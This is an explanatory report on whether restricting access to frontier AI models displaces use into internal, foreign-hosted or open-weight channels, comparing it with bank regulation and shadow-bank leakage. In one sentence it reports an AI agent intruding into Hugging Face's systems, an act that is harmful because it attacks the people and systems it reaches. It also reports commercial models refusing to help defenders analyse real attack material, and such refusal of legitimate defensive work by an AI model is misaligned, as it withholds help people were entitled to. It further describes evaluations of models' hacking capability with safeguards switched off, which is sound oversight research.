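# Do access restrictions push frontier AI deployment into less observable channels?

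## What counts as moving AI deployment out of sight?

An access restriction is any rule or company decision that limits who may use an AI model. In 2026 such restrictions became a regular feature of frontier AI, meaning models at or near the highest general capability at the time. The US government began to vet the strongest models before release, and the developers OpenAI and Anthropic offered some models only to approved customers. Officials worried mainly about hacking. But use that a restriction blocks in one place may continue inside the company, abroad, or on users' own machines. People outside the developer may then learn less about who uses the model, for what, and with what effect. A model's observability is how much outsiders can learn about these things.

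### Where a frontier model can run

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges release options into six levels, from systems kept within the developer to systems that anyone can download in full. A slightly different division into five channels is better for tracking how deployment moves.

Public deployment means that anyone who accepts ordinary terms can use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other software send it requests). The model stays on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. Selected access uses the same technical setup, but only vetted organisations or government bodies can use the model. Anthropic uses both for its most capable models. Its *Covered Models* page lists Claude Fable 5.2 as generally available and Claude Mythos 5.2 as open only to approved partners.

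In internal deployment, only the company that built the model uses it. A foreign-hosted model runs on servers in another country, outside the direct authority of the government that imposed the restriction. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with enough hardware can then run it without the developer.

The boundary is unclear, especially for internal use. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term "internal deployment" for systems available exclusively to the developing organisation. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) defines it by task, so a model counts if it does AI research, generates training data or maintains core infrastructure inside the lab, even if the public can use the same model.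 The task-based definition is better for judging risk, but the exclusive one is better for judging whether deployment has moved out of sight, because a public model that staff also use is still available to the public.

### Who can see the use

| Channel | Developer | Cloud host | Regulator | Researchers and the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public deployment | Prompts and outputs, with exceptions | Billing and computing load; prompts for some models | Public signals, plus any reports the law requires | Can test the model themselves; user reports and press |
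| Selected access | Much the same as for public models | Much the same | Sometimes the customer list, if officials approve it | Announcements by the company and its partners |
| Internal deployment | Whatever it decides to log | Computing load, if the developer rents servers | Confidential summaries under some laws | What the company publishes |
| Foreign-hosted | The foreign developer sees its own traffic | The foreign host sees its own customers | No direct authority over either | Can test the model if the service is open to them |
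| Open-weight, own machines | Nothing direct | Nothing | Nothing direct | Can inspect the model, but not its use |

A company's use of an AI model can become harder for the developer to observe even when the company keeps the same model and the same public channel. Anthropic keeps the prompts and outputs of its Covered Models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse can be detected only across many requests. When customers use the Covered Models Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 through Amazon's cloud, Amazon keeps what they send for up to 30 days and may review it, but Anthropic does not receive it, according to AWS's *Data retention* guide. For Claude Opus 4.8 on the same service, nobody retains the data. Anthropic is also introducing an option for business customers to hold the monitoring data in their own cloud infrastructure.

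A cloud host can notice a large block of AI activity without knowing what it is for. In *Governing Through the Cloud*, Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) judged that a host could probably use billing records and basic technical data to tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, and how much computing power the job consumed. Finer detail, such as what data went into training, would require access to the customer's own code and data.

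Regulators and the public rely heavily on user complaints, independent researchers' tests, press coverage and rivals' searches for weaknesses, though nobody designed these signals for oversight. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal deployment produces none of them. Outsiders learn only what the company releases, and a regulator cannot independently establish which internal systems exist. Stix and colleagues quote the 2025 International AI Safety Report, an assessment by a large international panel of experts, for its statement that very little is publicly known about internal deployments.

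Open-weight models are an odd case because researchers can examine the models closely, but their use is hard to observe. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that once people have downloaded the weights, the developer has no central point from which to monitor use. Only indirect evidence remains, such as patterns of abuse on comparable hosted models, or modified versions that users post publicly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that developers cannot recall the models after release. Kembery, Bucknall and Simpson (2024), in *Model Access should be a Key Concern in AI Governance*, call this a paradox, since openness about the model might reduce transparency about its use.

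The adoption of open models can still be partly measured. *The ATOM Report* (2026) tracked about 1,500 open models on Hugging Face, a public platform for sharing models, and counted over 3 billion downloads between November 2023 and March 2026. It also used monthly traffic figures for the ten most used open models on OpenRouter, a service that gives people access to models hosted by others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggested that such platforms could publish regular reports on adoption. These figures help, but downloads don't measure how much a model is used, since a single download may come from a curious student or from a company that runs the model all day.

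Whether a deployment has moved out of sight therefore depends on who is observing it. When a developer restricts a public model to government-approved customers, officials may well learn more about its users, while independent researchers lose the chance to test it.

### The kinds of restriction

A delay postpones public release. Solaiman recounts that in 2019 OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied possible harms. More recently, O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* that an executive order of June 2026 set up a framework for the federal government to vet the most advanced systems for up to 30 days before release, with participation described as voluntary.

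User vetting, unlike model vetting, determines who gets access. A company may vet users itself, as Anthropic does with its approved partners, or a government may do it. OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 Sol only to customers the Trump administration had approved. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, described the change as a shift of power from the companies to the government.

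Other restrictions bar foreign nationals or refuse service in certain countries. A forced withdrawal removes a model that people already use. One kind of restriction can lead to another. In June 2026, a US directive barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and the company took both offline altogether. InfoQ (2026) reported that Anthropic asked Amazon's cloud to revoke access for all users. Any measure of a restriction's effect has to start from the users it actually cut off, who may far outnumber those named in its text.

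The kinds of restriction also create different incentives. A user who expects a 30-day delay to end can wait, but a firm that loses access overnight to a model its product is built on has to find an alternative that week or stop offering the product.

### Stopped, moved, or growing anyway

Suppose a small security firm uses a frontier model to look for flaws in its clients' software, and a new rule cuts off its access. The rule has suppressed some use of AI if the firm's staff go back to reading code by hand, and displaced it if they download an open-weight model they would not otherwise have used. If they had already planned to switch to that model next month to save money, the growth in open-weight use is unrelated to the rule, even though the download figures look the same.

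Suppression and displacement can also follow one another for the same restriction. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, models this with a waiting time. A person without access looks for an adequate substitute, which might be a foreign release, access resold by an intermediary, stolen weights, or a copy made by distillation (training a new model on the outputs of the restricted one). Each route has a rate at which it succeeds, and if the routes are independent the rates add up to a total, λ. The probability of having a substitute by time t is then

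1 − e^(−λt).

Commey's baseline sets λ, the rate at which a group finds substitutes, at 0.95 a year for sophisticated adversaries and 0.70 for the scattered defenders who protect software. Those rates imply average waits of about 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, 61% of the adversaries and 50% of the defenders would have found a substitute. λ is near zero for casual wrongdoers with no route to a substitute, so the restriction keeps working on them.

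The rates are assumptions, and people who have a substitute may not use it. The model is still useful because it implies that a study's findings depend on when it is done. A study one month after a restriction would find mostly suppression, while a study of the same restriction two years later could find mostly displacement.

Growth unrelated to restrictions is a particular problem for internal deployment because AI companies have strong reasons to use their best systems in-house, chiefly to speed up AI research. Stix and colleagues argue that companies may increasingly cut back external deployment for competitive gain, even without restrictions. A rise in internal use after a new rule is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the rule caused the increase.

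The hidden share of AI use can mislead because it can rise even when hidden use does not. Suppose there are 100 units of visible use and 25 of hidden use, so 20% of all use is hidden. If a rule cuts visible use to 60 and nobody moves to a hidden channel, hidden use stays at 25 but now makes up 29% of the total. A headline that AI use is "going underground" would fit the change in proportion, but no user has moved. Outsiders still see a smaller fraction of use, which may matter for oversight, but the remedy differs from the one for displacement. Loosening the rule would restore the old proportion by increasing visible use, with no users returning from hidden channels.

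### The leakage rate

Climate policy has a ready-made measure for the part that moves. When some countries limit emissions, factories may relocate to countries that do not. The IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report* (2007), from the UN's climate science panel, defines carbon leakage as the increase in emissions outside the acting countries divided by the reduction inside them. A later definition, which appears in a glossary entry, IPBES's *leakage effect*, measures the reduction relative to a baseline and counts the outside increase that the policy induced. Applied to AI:

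leakage rate = (rise in uncovered activity − rise that would have come anyway) ÷ fall in covered activity

Suppose a rule cuts covered activity by 100 units and uncovered activity rises by 40, of which 10 would have happened without the rule. Displacement is then 30 units, and the leakage rate is 30%. Ignoring the baseline increase of 10 units would give a rate of 40%.

The 10, however, is an estimate of what would have happened without the rule, which nobody can observe, and the leakage rate is sensitive to it. If the true figure were 0, the rate would be 40%, and if it were 30, the rate would be 10%. The fall in covered activity must also be measured against what would have happened without the rule. If covered use would otherwise have grown by 20 units, the rule would have removed 120, and the same 30 displaced units would make a leakage rate of 25%.

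Leakage is harder to measure for AI than for carbon dioxide, where a tonne is the same in any country. An hour of work by a frontier model is not equivalent to an hour by the weaker model that a displaced user may have to settle for. The leakage rate for the same event could therefore differ considerably depending on whether it is measured in users, text processed or tasks completed. The numerator, which is the use that reappears elsewhere, is also harder to measure than the denominator because the channels where use might reappear have the poorest records.

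### Why people compare AI with banking

A regulatory perimeter separates the firms or activities that a set of rules covers from those it does not. In *Fenceposts Without a Fence*, Di Lucido, Tabor and Zhang (2023) examine the perimeter around American banking, where a charter grants the right to do banking business and imposes conditions in return. They find that this perimeter is often "quite easily breached". A shadow bank is a lender that takes no deposits and so falls outside bank regulation.

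AI resembles finance in that one group of suppliers faces tighter rules, close substitutes are available outside those rules, and regulators know much less about what happens there. Policy proposals for AI already borrow from finance. Heim and colleagues, for instance, draw on the rules that require financial institutions to verify their customers' identities.

The comparison is useful mainly because economists have measured leakage in lending, including in American mortgages. *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek, 2014) studied Britain, where the regulator set a separate capital requirement for each bank it supervised. When requirements tightened, those banks lent less. UK branches of foreign banks, which answered to regulators in their home countries, lent more, offsetting about one-third of the initial reduction. The estimate was possible because lending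 data were available for both groups. For frontier AI, developers and cloud hosts hold detailed records of the deployment that restrictions cover, but much of the deployment outside those restrictions has no comparable record.

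## What happened when banks faced tighter rules than their rivals?

In Britain and elsewhere, economists have measured how lending moves when regulators tighten the rules on banks. Much of the evidence from outside Britain comes from the United States after the 2008 financial crisis. Regulators there made banks hold more capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Banks also paid large settlements over mortgages from before the crisis. Most of the new rules did not apply to shadow banks, which competed for many of the same borrowers.

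### American mortgages

Buchak, Matvos and colleagues found in *Fintech, Regulatory Arbitrage, and the Rise of Shadow Banks* (2017, revised 2018) that shadow banks' share of new American home loans rose from about 30% in 2007 to 50% in 2015. Among loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, which serve borrowers with weaker credit, the share rose from about 45% to 75%.

Some of this growth may have been a recovery. Shadow banks had made roughly 30% of the loans from the 20 largest lenders in 2004–2006. When investors stopped buying risky mortgages in 2007, many shadow banks went bankrupt or sold themselves to banks, and at the worst point of the recession their share among the 50 largest lenders fell to about 15%. Still, 50% is well above the pre-crisis level.

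New rules might have held the banks back, or online lenders might simply have offered a better product. Buchak and colleagues separated these explanations by comparing counties. A bank faces the same national rules everywhere, but its troubles matter more in a county where it makes most of the loans than in one where it makes few. The economists therefore averaged each burden across a county's banks, weighting every bank by its share of local lending in 2008:

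exposure of a county = sum over its banks of (burden on the bank × the bank's share of county lending in 2008)

Suppose one bank made 60% of a county's loans in 2008 and another made the remaining 40%. The first later raised its capital ratio (capital as a percentage of risk-adjusted assets) by 8 percentage points, and the second raised its ratio by 3. The county's exposure is 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 3 = 6 percentage points.

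Buchak and colleagues then used a difference-in-differences test to check whether shadow banks gained more between 2008 and 2015 in the exposed counties than elsewhere. Because the test compares changes across places, anything that affected every county equally, such as a fall in national interest rates, cancels out. They ran the test separately for four burdens. The table shows the extra gain for shadow banks, in percentage points, in a county whose exposure was one standard deviation higher. The last column shows the growth in their lending as a percentage of all lending in the county in 2008.

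| Burden on banks | Measure of a county's exposure | Gain in market share | Growth in lending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher capital ratios | Rise in local banks' capital ratios, 2008–2015 | 3.4 | 3.4 |
| Stricter capital rules for mortgage servicing rights (the right to collect loan payments for a fee) | Servicing rights relative to local banks' capital | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Mortgage lawsuits | Local banks' settlements, 2008–2015 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
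| Closure of the Office of Thrift Supervision, a regulator with a reputation for leniency | Share of 2008 lending by firms under its supervision | 1.2 | 5.2 |

Shadow banks gained about 20 percentage points of market share on average over the period. One standard deviation more exposure to rising capital ratios was associated with an additional gain of about a sixth of that average. The four effects can't simply be added up, because a bank that was rebuilding its capital may also have been paying settlements.

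The lending column shows that shadow banks made more loans in the exposed counties, so their share did not rise only because banks shrank. But for lawsuits and the closure of the lenient regulator, their lending rose much more than their share did, which implies that total mortgage lending also grew faster in those counties. Stronger local demand may account for some of that extra lending.

The timing strengthens the case that regulation was a cause. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a lenient regulator, closed in 2011, and the Federal Reserve finalised the rule on servicing rights in 2013. Buchak and colleagues compared the fifth of counties most exposed to each change with the rest. Shadow banks' relative share jumped in 2011 in the counties that had depended on the Office, and in 2013 in those whose banks held many servicing rights. A gradual national shift to online lending would not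 produce jumps in those counties in those years.

Banks may also have built up capital because they saw few good loans to make, in which case weak demand would explain both the extra capital and the missing loans. To address this, the economists used only the part of the build-up that they could predict from the capital banks lost between 2006 and 2008, and the result held. This check isn't conclusive, because the banks that lost most in the crisis may have lent in places where the housing market collapsed hardest, but it supports the same conclusion as the county tests and the timing.

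### How much of the growth came from regulation?

The county tests show that regulation mattered, but they can't divide the national growth into causes. For that, Buchak and colleagues built a model in which three kinds of lender compete: banks, shadow banks with conventional loan officers, and online "fintech" shadow banks. In simplified form, the banks' share of the market is

bank share = γB ÷ (γB + N + F).

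B, N and F stand for the total attraction of banks, conventional shadow banks and fintech lenders. Each depends on how many lenders there are, what interest they charge and how good their service is. The economists multiply B by a factor γ to reflect how regulation reduces a bank's chance of lending to a given borrower, and they set γ to 1 in 2008. If B is 70, N is 25 and F is 5, banks have 70% of the market when γ is 1. If regulation then cuts γ to 0.5 and nothing else changes, their share falls to 35 ÷ 65, or 54%.

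In the model, shadow banks hardly grew when the regulatory parameter γ and the quality of fintech service were both held at their 2008 levels. They gained about 12 percentage points when only regulation tightened, and about 6 when only technology improved. In the second case, fintech lenders took some business from conventional shadow banks as well as from banks. About 2 points of the growth remained unexplained. The paper's headline estimate that regulation accounts for roughly 60% of shadow bank growth and technology for roughly 30% comes from these figures.

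The split depends heavily on how the model measures regulation. Buchak and colleagues can't observe the regulatory burden, γ, directly, so they infer it from how far banks fell behind conventional shadow banks after allowing for interest rates. They assume that the difference in service quality between the two groups stayed constant. If borrowers turned away from banks for another reason, such as the scandals over how banks handled foreclosures, the model would count that as regulation too. The 60% is therefore a rough estimate. The timing gives it some support, because the burden in the model starts to rise substantially only after 2011, about when many of the new rules arrived.

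On average, banks and shadow banks charged similar borrowers interest rates within 0.01 percentage points of each other. Conventional shadow banks charged about 0.03 points less than banks, and fintech lenders charged 0.13 points more. If regulation had worked mainly by making bank loans more expensive, shadow banks could have undercut banks by more. It looks as though banks made fewer loans instead, and some borrowers went elsewhere.

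In the model, regulation accounts for 60% of shadow banks' growth. This differs from the leakage rate, which is the share of banks' lost lending that reappeared elsewhere. For example, banks might start with 70 units of lending and shadow banks with 30. If new rules cut bank lending to 50 and shadow banks replace all of it, both end up with 50. If the rules cut bank lending to 40 and shadow banks add only 10, both end up with 40. Shadow banks' share rises from 30% to 50% either way, but the leakage rate is 100% in the first case and 33% in the second. Buchak and colleagues conclude only that shadow banks "partially filled" the gaps that banks left.

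These mortgages also stayed visible after they moved, because lenders of both kinds report their applications under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act. The economists used those reports to follow the loans from one group to the other. Lending can leave the regulatory perimeter without becoming less observable, and that is mostly what happened in this market.

### The 2013 guidance on risky corporate loans

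A leveraged loan is a loan to a company that already has a lot of debt or a weak credit rating. Such loans often finance takeovers. On 21 March 2013, the US Federal Reserve, the OCC (Office of the Comptroller of the Currency) and the FDIC (Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) issued joint guidance meant to restrain the banks they supervised from making the riskiest leveraged loans. The guidance did not apply to investment funds and other lenders outside their supervision.

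Banks also largely kept lending as before for more than a year and a half. Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, found that the guidance affected lending only after regulators clarified it on 7 November 2014 by publishing answers to frequently asked questions. The effect then fell mainly on large banks under close supervision. In a separate study of the same guidance, *Prudential policies and their impact on credit in the United States*, Calem, Correa and Lee (2016) also found that regulated banks cut back on risky loans only after the clarifications.

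Anyone evaluating the guidance in the summer of 2014 would therefore have concluded that it had neither reduced nor displaced lending. In November, the banks came to understand more clearly what their supervisors expected. Evaluations of AI rules that are only a few months old call for the same caution, particularly if participation is voluntary or officials haven't yet explained what the rules require.

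Nonbanks picked up business that the banks lost. Seru (2019), in *Regulating Banks in the Era of Fintech Shadow Banks*, wrote that nonbanks accounted for a substantial part of the growth in leveraged lending, "especially the most aggressive kinds". Kim and colleagues did not find that nonbanks had laxer lending policies than banks. Both claims may be true, since nonbanks could take on a larger share of the risky deals while judging each one about as strictly as a bank would. Kim and colleagues provide the better evidence on lending standards because they examined lending policies directly, whereas Seru was describing the market.

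Kim and colleagues found that nonbanks borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to pay for their growing leveraged lending. A bank that no longer lends to an indebted company may instead lend to a fund that does. If the company fails, the fund's own investors usually take the first losses, so the bank is safer than it would be with a direct loan, but it is still exposed. Its books now show a loan to the fund instead of the company. This is the "revolving door" in the paper's title. The guidance reduced banks' own leveraged lending, but the economists were less sure that it made the financial system safer.

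### How the guidance ended

Before regulators abandoned the guidance, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that it was legally a rule. Regulators therefore should have submitted it to Congress for review, but they never did. Seru noted in 2019 that regulators had already reversed several parts of it.

On 5 December 2025, two of the three regulators withdrew both the guidance and the clarifications. One reason they gave in their joint statement, published by the OCC (2025), was that the guidance had significantly reduced regulated banks' share of leveraged lending and significantly increased nonbanks' share, "pushing this type of lending outside of the regulatory perimeter". They also called it too broad, because it covered some loans to financially strong companies that they had never meant to include.

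The study by Kim and colleagues supports the regulators on the direction of the effect. It doesn't show that the guidance caused all the growth in nonbank lending over the next decade, and the regulators did not estimate in their statement how much it caused. It is also unclear whether withdrawing the guidance will bring the lending back. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025), a law firm's briefing, suggested only that the change could create more competition in private credit, in which investment funds lend directly to companies. The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal. Mayer Brown noted that the Fed's version of the guidance remained in place, although it was an open question whether it had any legal effect.

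The other two regulators replaced the guidance with general principles. Banks should still monitor their leveraged lending, including indirect exposure through funds, but each bank now decides for itself what counts as a leveraged loan. According to the OCC's *Leveraged Lending* (2025), a bulletin to the banks it supervises, examiners will adjust their checks to the size, complexity and risk of a bank's business. The change gives banks more freedom to compete for loans that had moved to lenders the guidance did not cover. It may also make total leveraged lending harder to measure, since two banks can now classify the same loan differently.

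### Capital requirements

The leveraged lending guidance targeted a particular kind of loan, while capital requirements apply to nearly every loan. A bank must fund part of each loan they cover with shareholders' money, and riskier loans require more of it. A bank that is short of capital can raise money from shareholders or hold fewer loans.

Nonbanks' share of funding for American syndicated loans, in which a group of lenders jointly finances one company, rose from about 20% in 1992 to 70% in 2014, according to Seru. Irani, Iyer, Meisenzahl and Peydró studied which of these loans banks gave up. Among banks that held pieces of the same loan, those with less capital were more likely to reduce their piece. Because these banks were lending to the same company, differences between borrowers could not explain the result. Nonbanks replaced banks particularly for loans with higher capital requirements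 and when capital was scarce.

Better technology or growing investor demand for loans would not obviously produce that pattern. But the rise began long before the 2008 crisis, so the rules that followed can explain only part of it.

The British study by Aiyar and colleagues relied on the fact that British capital requirements applied to foreign banks' UK subsidiaries, which are separate British companies, but not to their UK branches, which are part of the foreign parent. Branches lent more when requirements rose for the regulated banks they competed with, offsetting about one-third of the initial cut in lending.

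That figure is close to a true leakage rate, which the American studies of market share do not provide. It implies that foreign branches offset only about one-third of the cut. But it counts only lending by those branches. Companies could also have sold bonds or borrowed directly from banks abroad, so the total leakage may have been higher.

Households also moved between lenders. Seru describes a 2018 study by Tang of an accounting change that made American banks bring more than $600 billion of assets onto their balance sheets in 2011. Most of these assets were consumer loans the banks had packaged for investors. The banks then had to count these loans when calculating their capital needs, and they tightened their standards for personal loans. In counties with more of the affected banks, applications to LendingClub, a website that matches borrowers with investors, rose by 25% in number and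 39% in value. But the market was tiny at the time. The 25% increase amounted to 0.07 extra applications per thousand inhabitants, which could replace very little of what banks had lent.

In 2011 the Federal Reserve began an annual test of whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Calem and colleagues found that the tested banks then approved a smaller share of applications for jumbo mortgages, which are too large for the government-backed mortgage companies to buy. Banks with weaker capital cut back more. This result alone does not show whether the rejected applicants borrowed from another lender or gave up on buying a home.

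### Growth that the rules did not cause

By 2015, nonbanks accounted for around 40% of the loans in six American lending markets with $12 trillion outstanding, according to Seru. The Structured Finance Association (2025), a trade group, highlighted further growth worldwide in *FSOC Report Shows Massive Growth in Global Nonbank Sector in 2024*.

Totals for the whole sector are a poor measure of displacement, because they include much more than lending that left banks. Seru cites a total of €42.3 trillion for the European Union at the end of 2017, up from €26 trillion a decade earlier. That total covers every financial firm except banks, insurers, pension funds and the clearing houses that stand between traders. Investment funds make up about a third of it, and many of them hold shares or bonds that no bank would have held.

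Even within lending, much of the growth would probably have happened under the old rules. Borrowers paid fintech lenders more than they would have paid a bank, which suggests they valued a fast online application. In business lending, Seru describes online firms that offer small companies loans too small to interest big banks. Because those loans are new lending, counting them as leakage would exaggerate the effect of regulation.

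Demand also grew. New leveraged loans in the United States rose by more than 40% between 2013 and 2017, to a record $1.03 trillion. In a market growing this fast, nonbanks can lend far more even if no borrower leaves a bank. Nonbanks also offered companies a wider choice of products, such as debt with some features of shares.

Customers don't always move to new competitors when banks face tighter rules. European banks also faced higher capital requirements, but Seru wrote in 2019 that technology had barely disrupted their retail business. One reason was that fintech firms lacked the customer transaction records they needed to offer many services. The banks had those records and did not have to share them.

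### When moving the risk is the aim

Leakage counts as failure only if the rule was meant to reduce the activity itself. Bank regulators often have a narrower goal. Governments guarantee bank deposits, so the public may have to cover a bank's losses on bad loans, and a regulator may be content for investors who can afford the losses to make the risky loans instead. Buchak and colleagues warn against reading the shift in mortgages they found as harmful, since lenders that don't depend on guaranteed deposits may be better for the stability of the banking system.

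Shadow banks sell nearly all the mortgages they make, and by 2015 almost half went to government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which buy home loans and guarantee them to investors. Nearly 80% of fintech lenders' loans had some form of government guarantee. Much of the risk therefore moved from one part of the government's balance sheet to another. In corporate lending, Seru suggests that risk may have moved to pension funds, mutual funds and insurers, whose losses would fall on ordinary savers.

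Whether such a policy has worked therefore depends on who ultimately bears the losses, and regulators have limited information about that. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports research by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which found that bank lending to private credit had grown over the past decade and that insight into the market was limited. In October 2026, Federal Reserve governor Lisa Cook said that private credit did not seem to add to the risks facing the financial system for now (Volkova, 2026, *Fed's Cook downplays systemic risks posed by private credit*). She added that regulators needed more information about it, which makes her reassurance hard to check.

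## When does a restricted activity move, and is AI like lending in this respect?

When British regulators raised capital requirements, foreign banks' branches offset about a third of the lending that regulated banks cut. When an accounting change reduced American consumer lending in 2011, LendingClub replaced very little of what was lost. Leakage varies this much because several conditions must hold at once before a restricted activity moves. People must still want it, and a supplier that the rule does not cover must offer an adequate substitute. That supplier must be able to get the funding or materials it needs, and customers must be able to switch without much expense or difficulty.

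A rule must also reduce the covered activity before any of it can move. Aiyar and colleagues point out that higher capital requirements cut lending only if shareholders' money costs a bank more than other funding, and only if the requirement changes how much capital the bank chooses to hold. Similarly, an AI vetting scheme does not displace any activity if it neither delays a release nor turns away a user.

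### How lending meets the conditions

Demand for mortgages survives a change in bank regulation because families still want to buy homes. A shadow bank loan is also a close to perfect substitute for a bank loan. It buys the same house, and Buchak and colleagues found almost no difference in average interest rates between the two.

Business loans are harder to replace. Aiyar and colleagues note that a loan contract can contain many pages of conditions written for one borrower, and the lender must check that the borrower keeps to them. Lenders also rely on local knowledge that doesn't appear in a company's accounts. A bank abroad therefore competes poorly, except for very large international companies' business. Aiyar and colleagues expected the strongest competition from lenders already in Britain but outside its capital rules, and foreign branches made up 173 of the 277 banks in their sample.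 The branches' home regulators typically required 8% capital. The British regulator had the same minimum but required up to 23% from some banks.

In the American mortgage market, shadow banks could expand because they sold nearly all their loans, while banks kept 30% to 50% of theirs. Private investors had largely stopped buying packaged mortgages after the crisis, so shadow banks relied on government-sponsored companies such as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to buy their loans. The federal government was restraining banks while its guarantees helped fund their competitors. Without those guarantees, much less lending might have moved to shadow banks.

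Switching is also easy for a mortgage borrower, who can choose a new lender when refinancing. Fintech lenders did most of their business in refinancing. A small firm gives up more by leaving a bank that has known it for ten years.

### How frontier AI meets them

*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) reports that when Anthropic took two models offline in June 2026, businesses that had built them into their work had to stop mid-task. Those businesses still wanted the models. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites broader evidence from a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, which found that 69% of organisations suspected, or had evidence, that employees were using public AI tools their employer had prohibited. Suspicion is weak evidence, and an employee who ignores an office policy risks less than a company that breaks export law. But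 the survey does suggest that demand for AI tools continues after they are banned.

Whether an adequate substitute exists depends on the task. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by about four months on a general index of capability since January 2026. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July, came close to the best closed models on office work. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) reports that it ranked second to Claude Fable 5 on a test built from long business projects.

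Kimi K3 was much weaker at hacking than the strongest closed models. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint assessment by British and American government institutes, which tested models on 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used browser component. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the most capable closed models did so on about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the attack in one attempt out of ten, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models.

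However, the evaluators had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would not have had the same capability. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, so a hacker may prefer it even though it is the weaker model.

Defenders can have the same experience. In July 2026 the model-sharing platform Hugging Face was investigating an AI agent's intrusion into its systems. Commey recounts that the commercial models the company tried first refused to analyse the real attack material. The team finished the job with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model that it ran itself. The substitute was good enough for that task, regardless of its rank on a general index.

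A user who loses a frontier model can also switch to a weaker model from the same company. On another general index, Kimi K3 scored about the same as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which the June directive did not cover. If the directive had still been in force in late July, a customer cut off from Claude Fable 5 could have moved to Opus 4.8, which was about as capable as the best open model. Any estimate of how much AI use moves to less observable channels has to exclude these switches, because the user stays on a model hosted by the same developer.

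Some suppliers are outside the American rules. Moonshot, for example, does not need US government approval to publish a model, although Woodward and Rogoyski warn that China could restrict its own companies' future releases.

Those suppliers have more trouble getting inputs than shadow banks did. The American government guaranteed many of the mortgages that shadow banks sold, but it restricts the export of advanced chips to Chinese AI developers. Taboga reports that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions after launching Kimi K3 because demand exceeded its capacity. Smuggling relieves some of the shortage. Gomes cites a US Justice Department case against a network that had smuggled at least $160 million in restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months, which is still little compared with a leading lab's budget.

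Price is not much of an obstacle to switching. Taboga reports that running one standard set of tests cost $2,437 with Kimi K3, compared with $3,443 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and $5,631 for Claude Fable 5, though Kimi K3 was less than half as fast as either. Other obstacles may matter more, because companies also buy support, contractual assurances and links to software they already use. In the year and a half after the Chinese company DeepSeek released its cheap open-weight model R1 in January 2025, use of open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed models kept growing too. Those customers could choose to stay. A customer who has lost access must switch or go without, so voluntary switching probably understates how much switching a restriction would cause.

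Gomes argues that the effect of restricting a model depends on what governments offer in its place. Users with no approved alternative would move to unsupervised tools and foreign providers, while a monitored cloud service with subsidised access would keep more of them visible to auditors. This fits the lending evidence, where customers went to the nearest adequate supplier. However, Gomes offers little direct measurement. Chip smuggling shows that demand for chips survived the export controls, but not where people went after losing access to a model.

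### How long a restriction holds

Even when a restricted activity can move, it may take time. In Commey's model, the rates λ of separate routes to a substitute add up because a person needs only one of them to work. If the routes are independent, the chance that all of them have failed by time t is the product of the chances that each has failed:

e^(−λ₁t) × e^(−λ₂t) × e^(−λ₃t) = e^(−(λ₁ + λ₂ + λ₃)t)

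Suppose a criminal group could buy access from a reseller, wait for a comparable foreign release, or distil the restricted model. These routes might have rates of 0.40, 0.30 and 0.25 a year, respectively. The total is 0.95, Commey's baseline for sophisticated adversaries, and the expected wait is 1 ÷ 0.95 = 1.05 years. If the government shuts down every reseller, the total falls to 0.55 and the expected wait rises to 1.82 years, about nine months longer. The group's chance of having a substitute after one year drops from 61% to 42%, but after three years it is still 81%.

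The split among the three routes is invented, and nobody has measured the total. Commey distinguishes the lag between comparable releases, which evaluators can estimate, from the time a particular group needs to obtain and use a substitute. The four-month lag of open-weight models therefore doesn't mean that everyone who loses access waits four months, because some people will lack the hardware and others will need a capability that the open model doesn't yet have.

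Closing one route may also speed up the others. In an extension of the model, Commey lets each group choose how hard to look for access, and groups that value access more look harder. If the criminals put more effort into distillation after losing their reseller, and the combined rate of the remaining routes rises from 0.55 to 0.75, the expected wait is 1.33 years, and the government gains about three months instead of nine.

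Countries may respond similarly. Woodward and Rogoyski compare AI with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny service in a crisis. Europe and China developed their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored its older one, GLONASS. Together the three projects cost tens of billions of dollars. Even allies did not want to depend on a service that another government could switch off.

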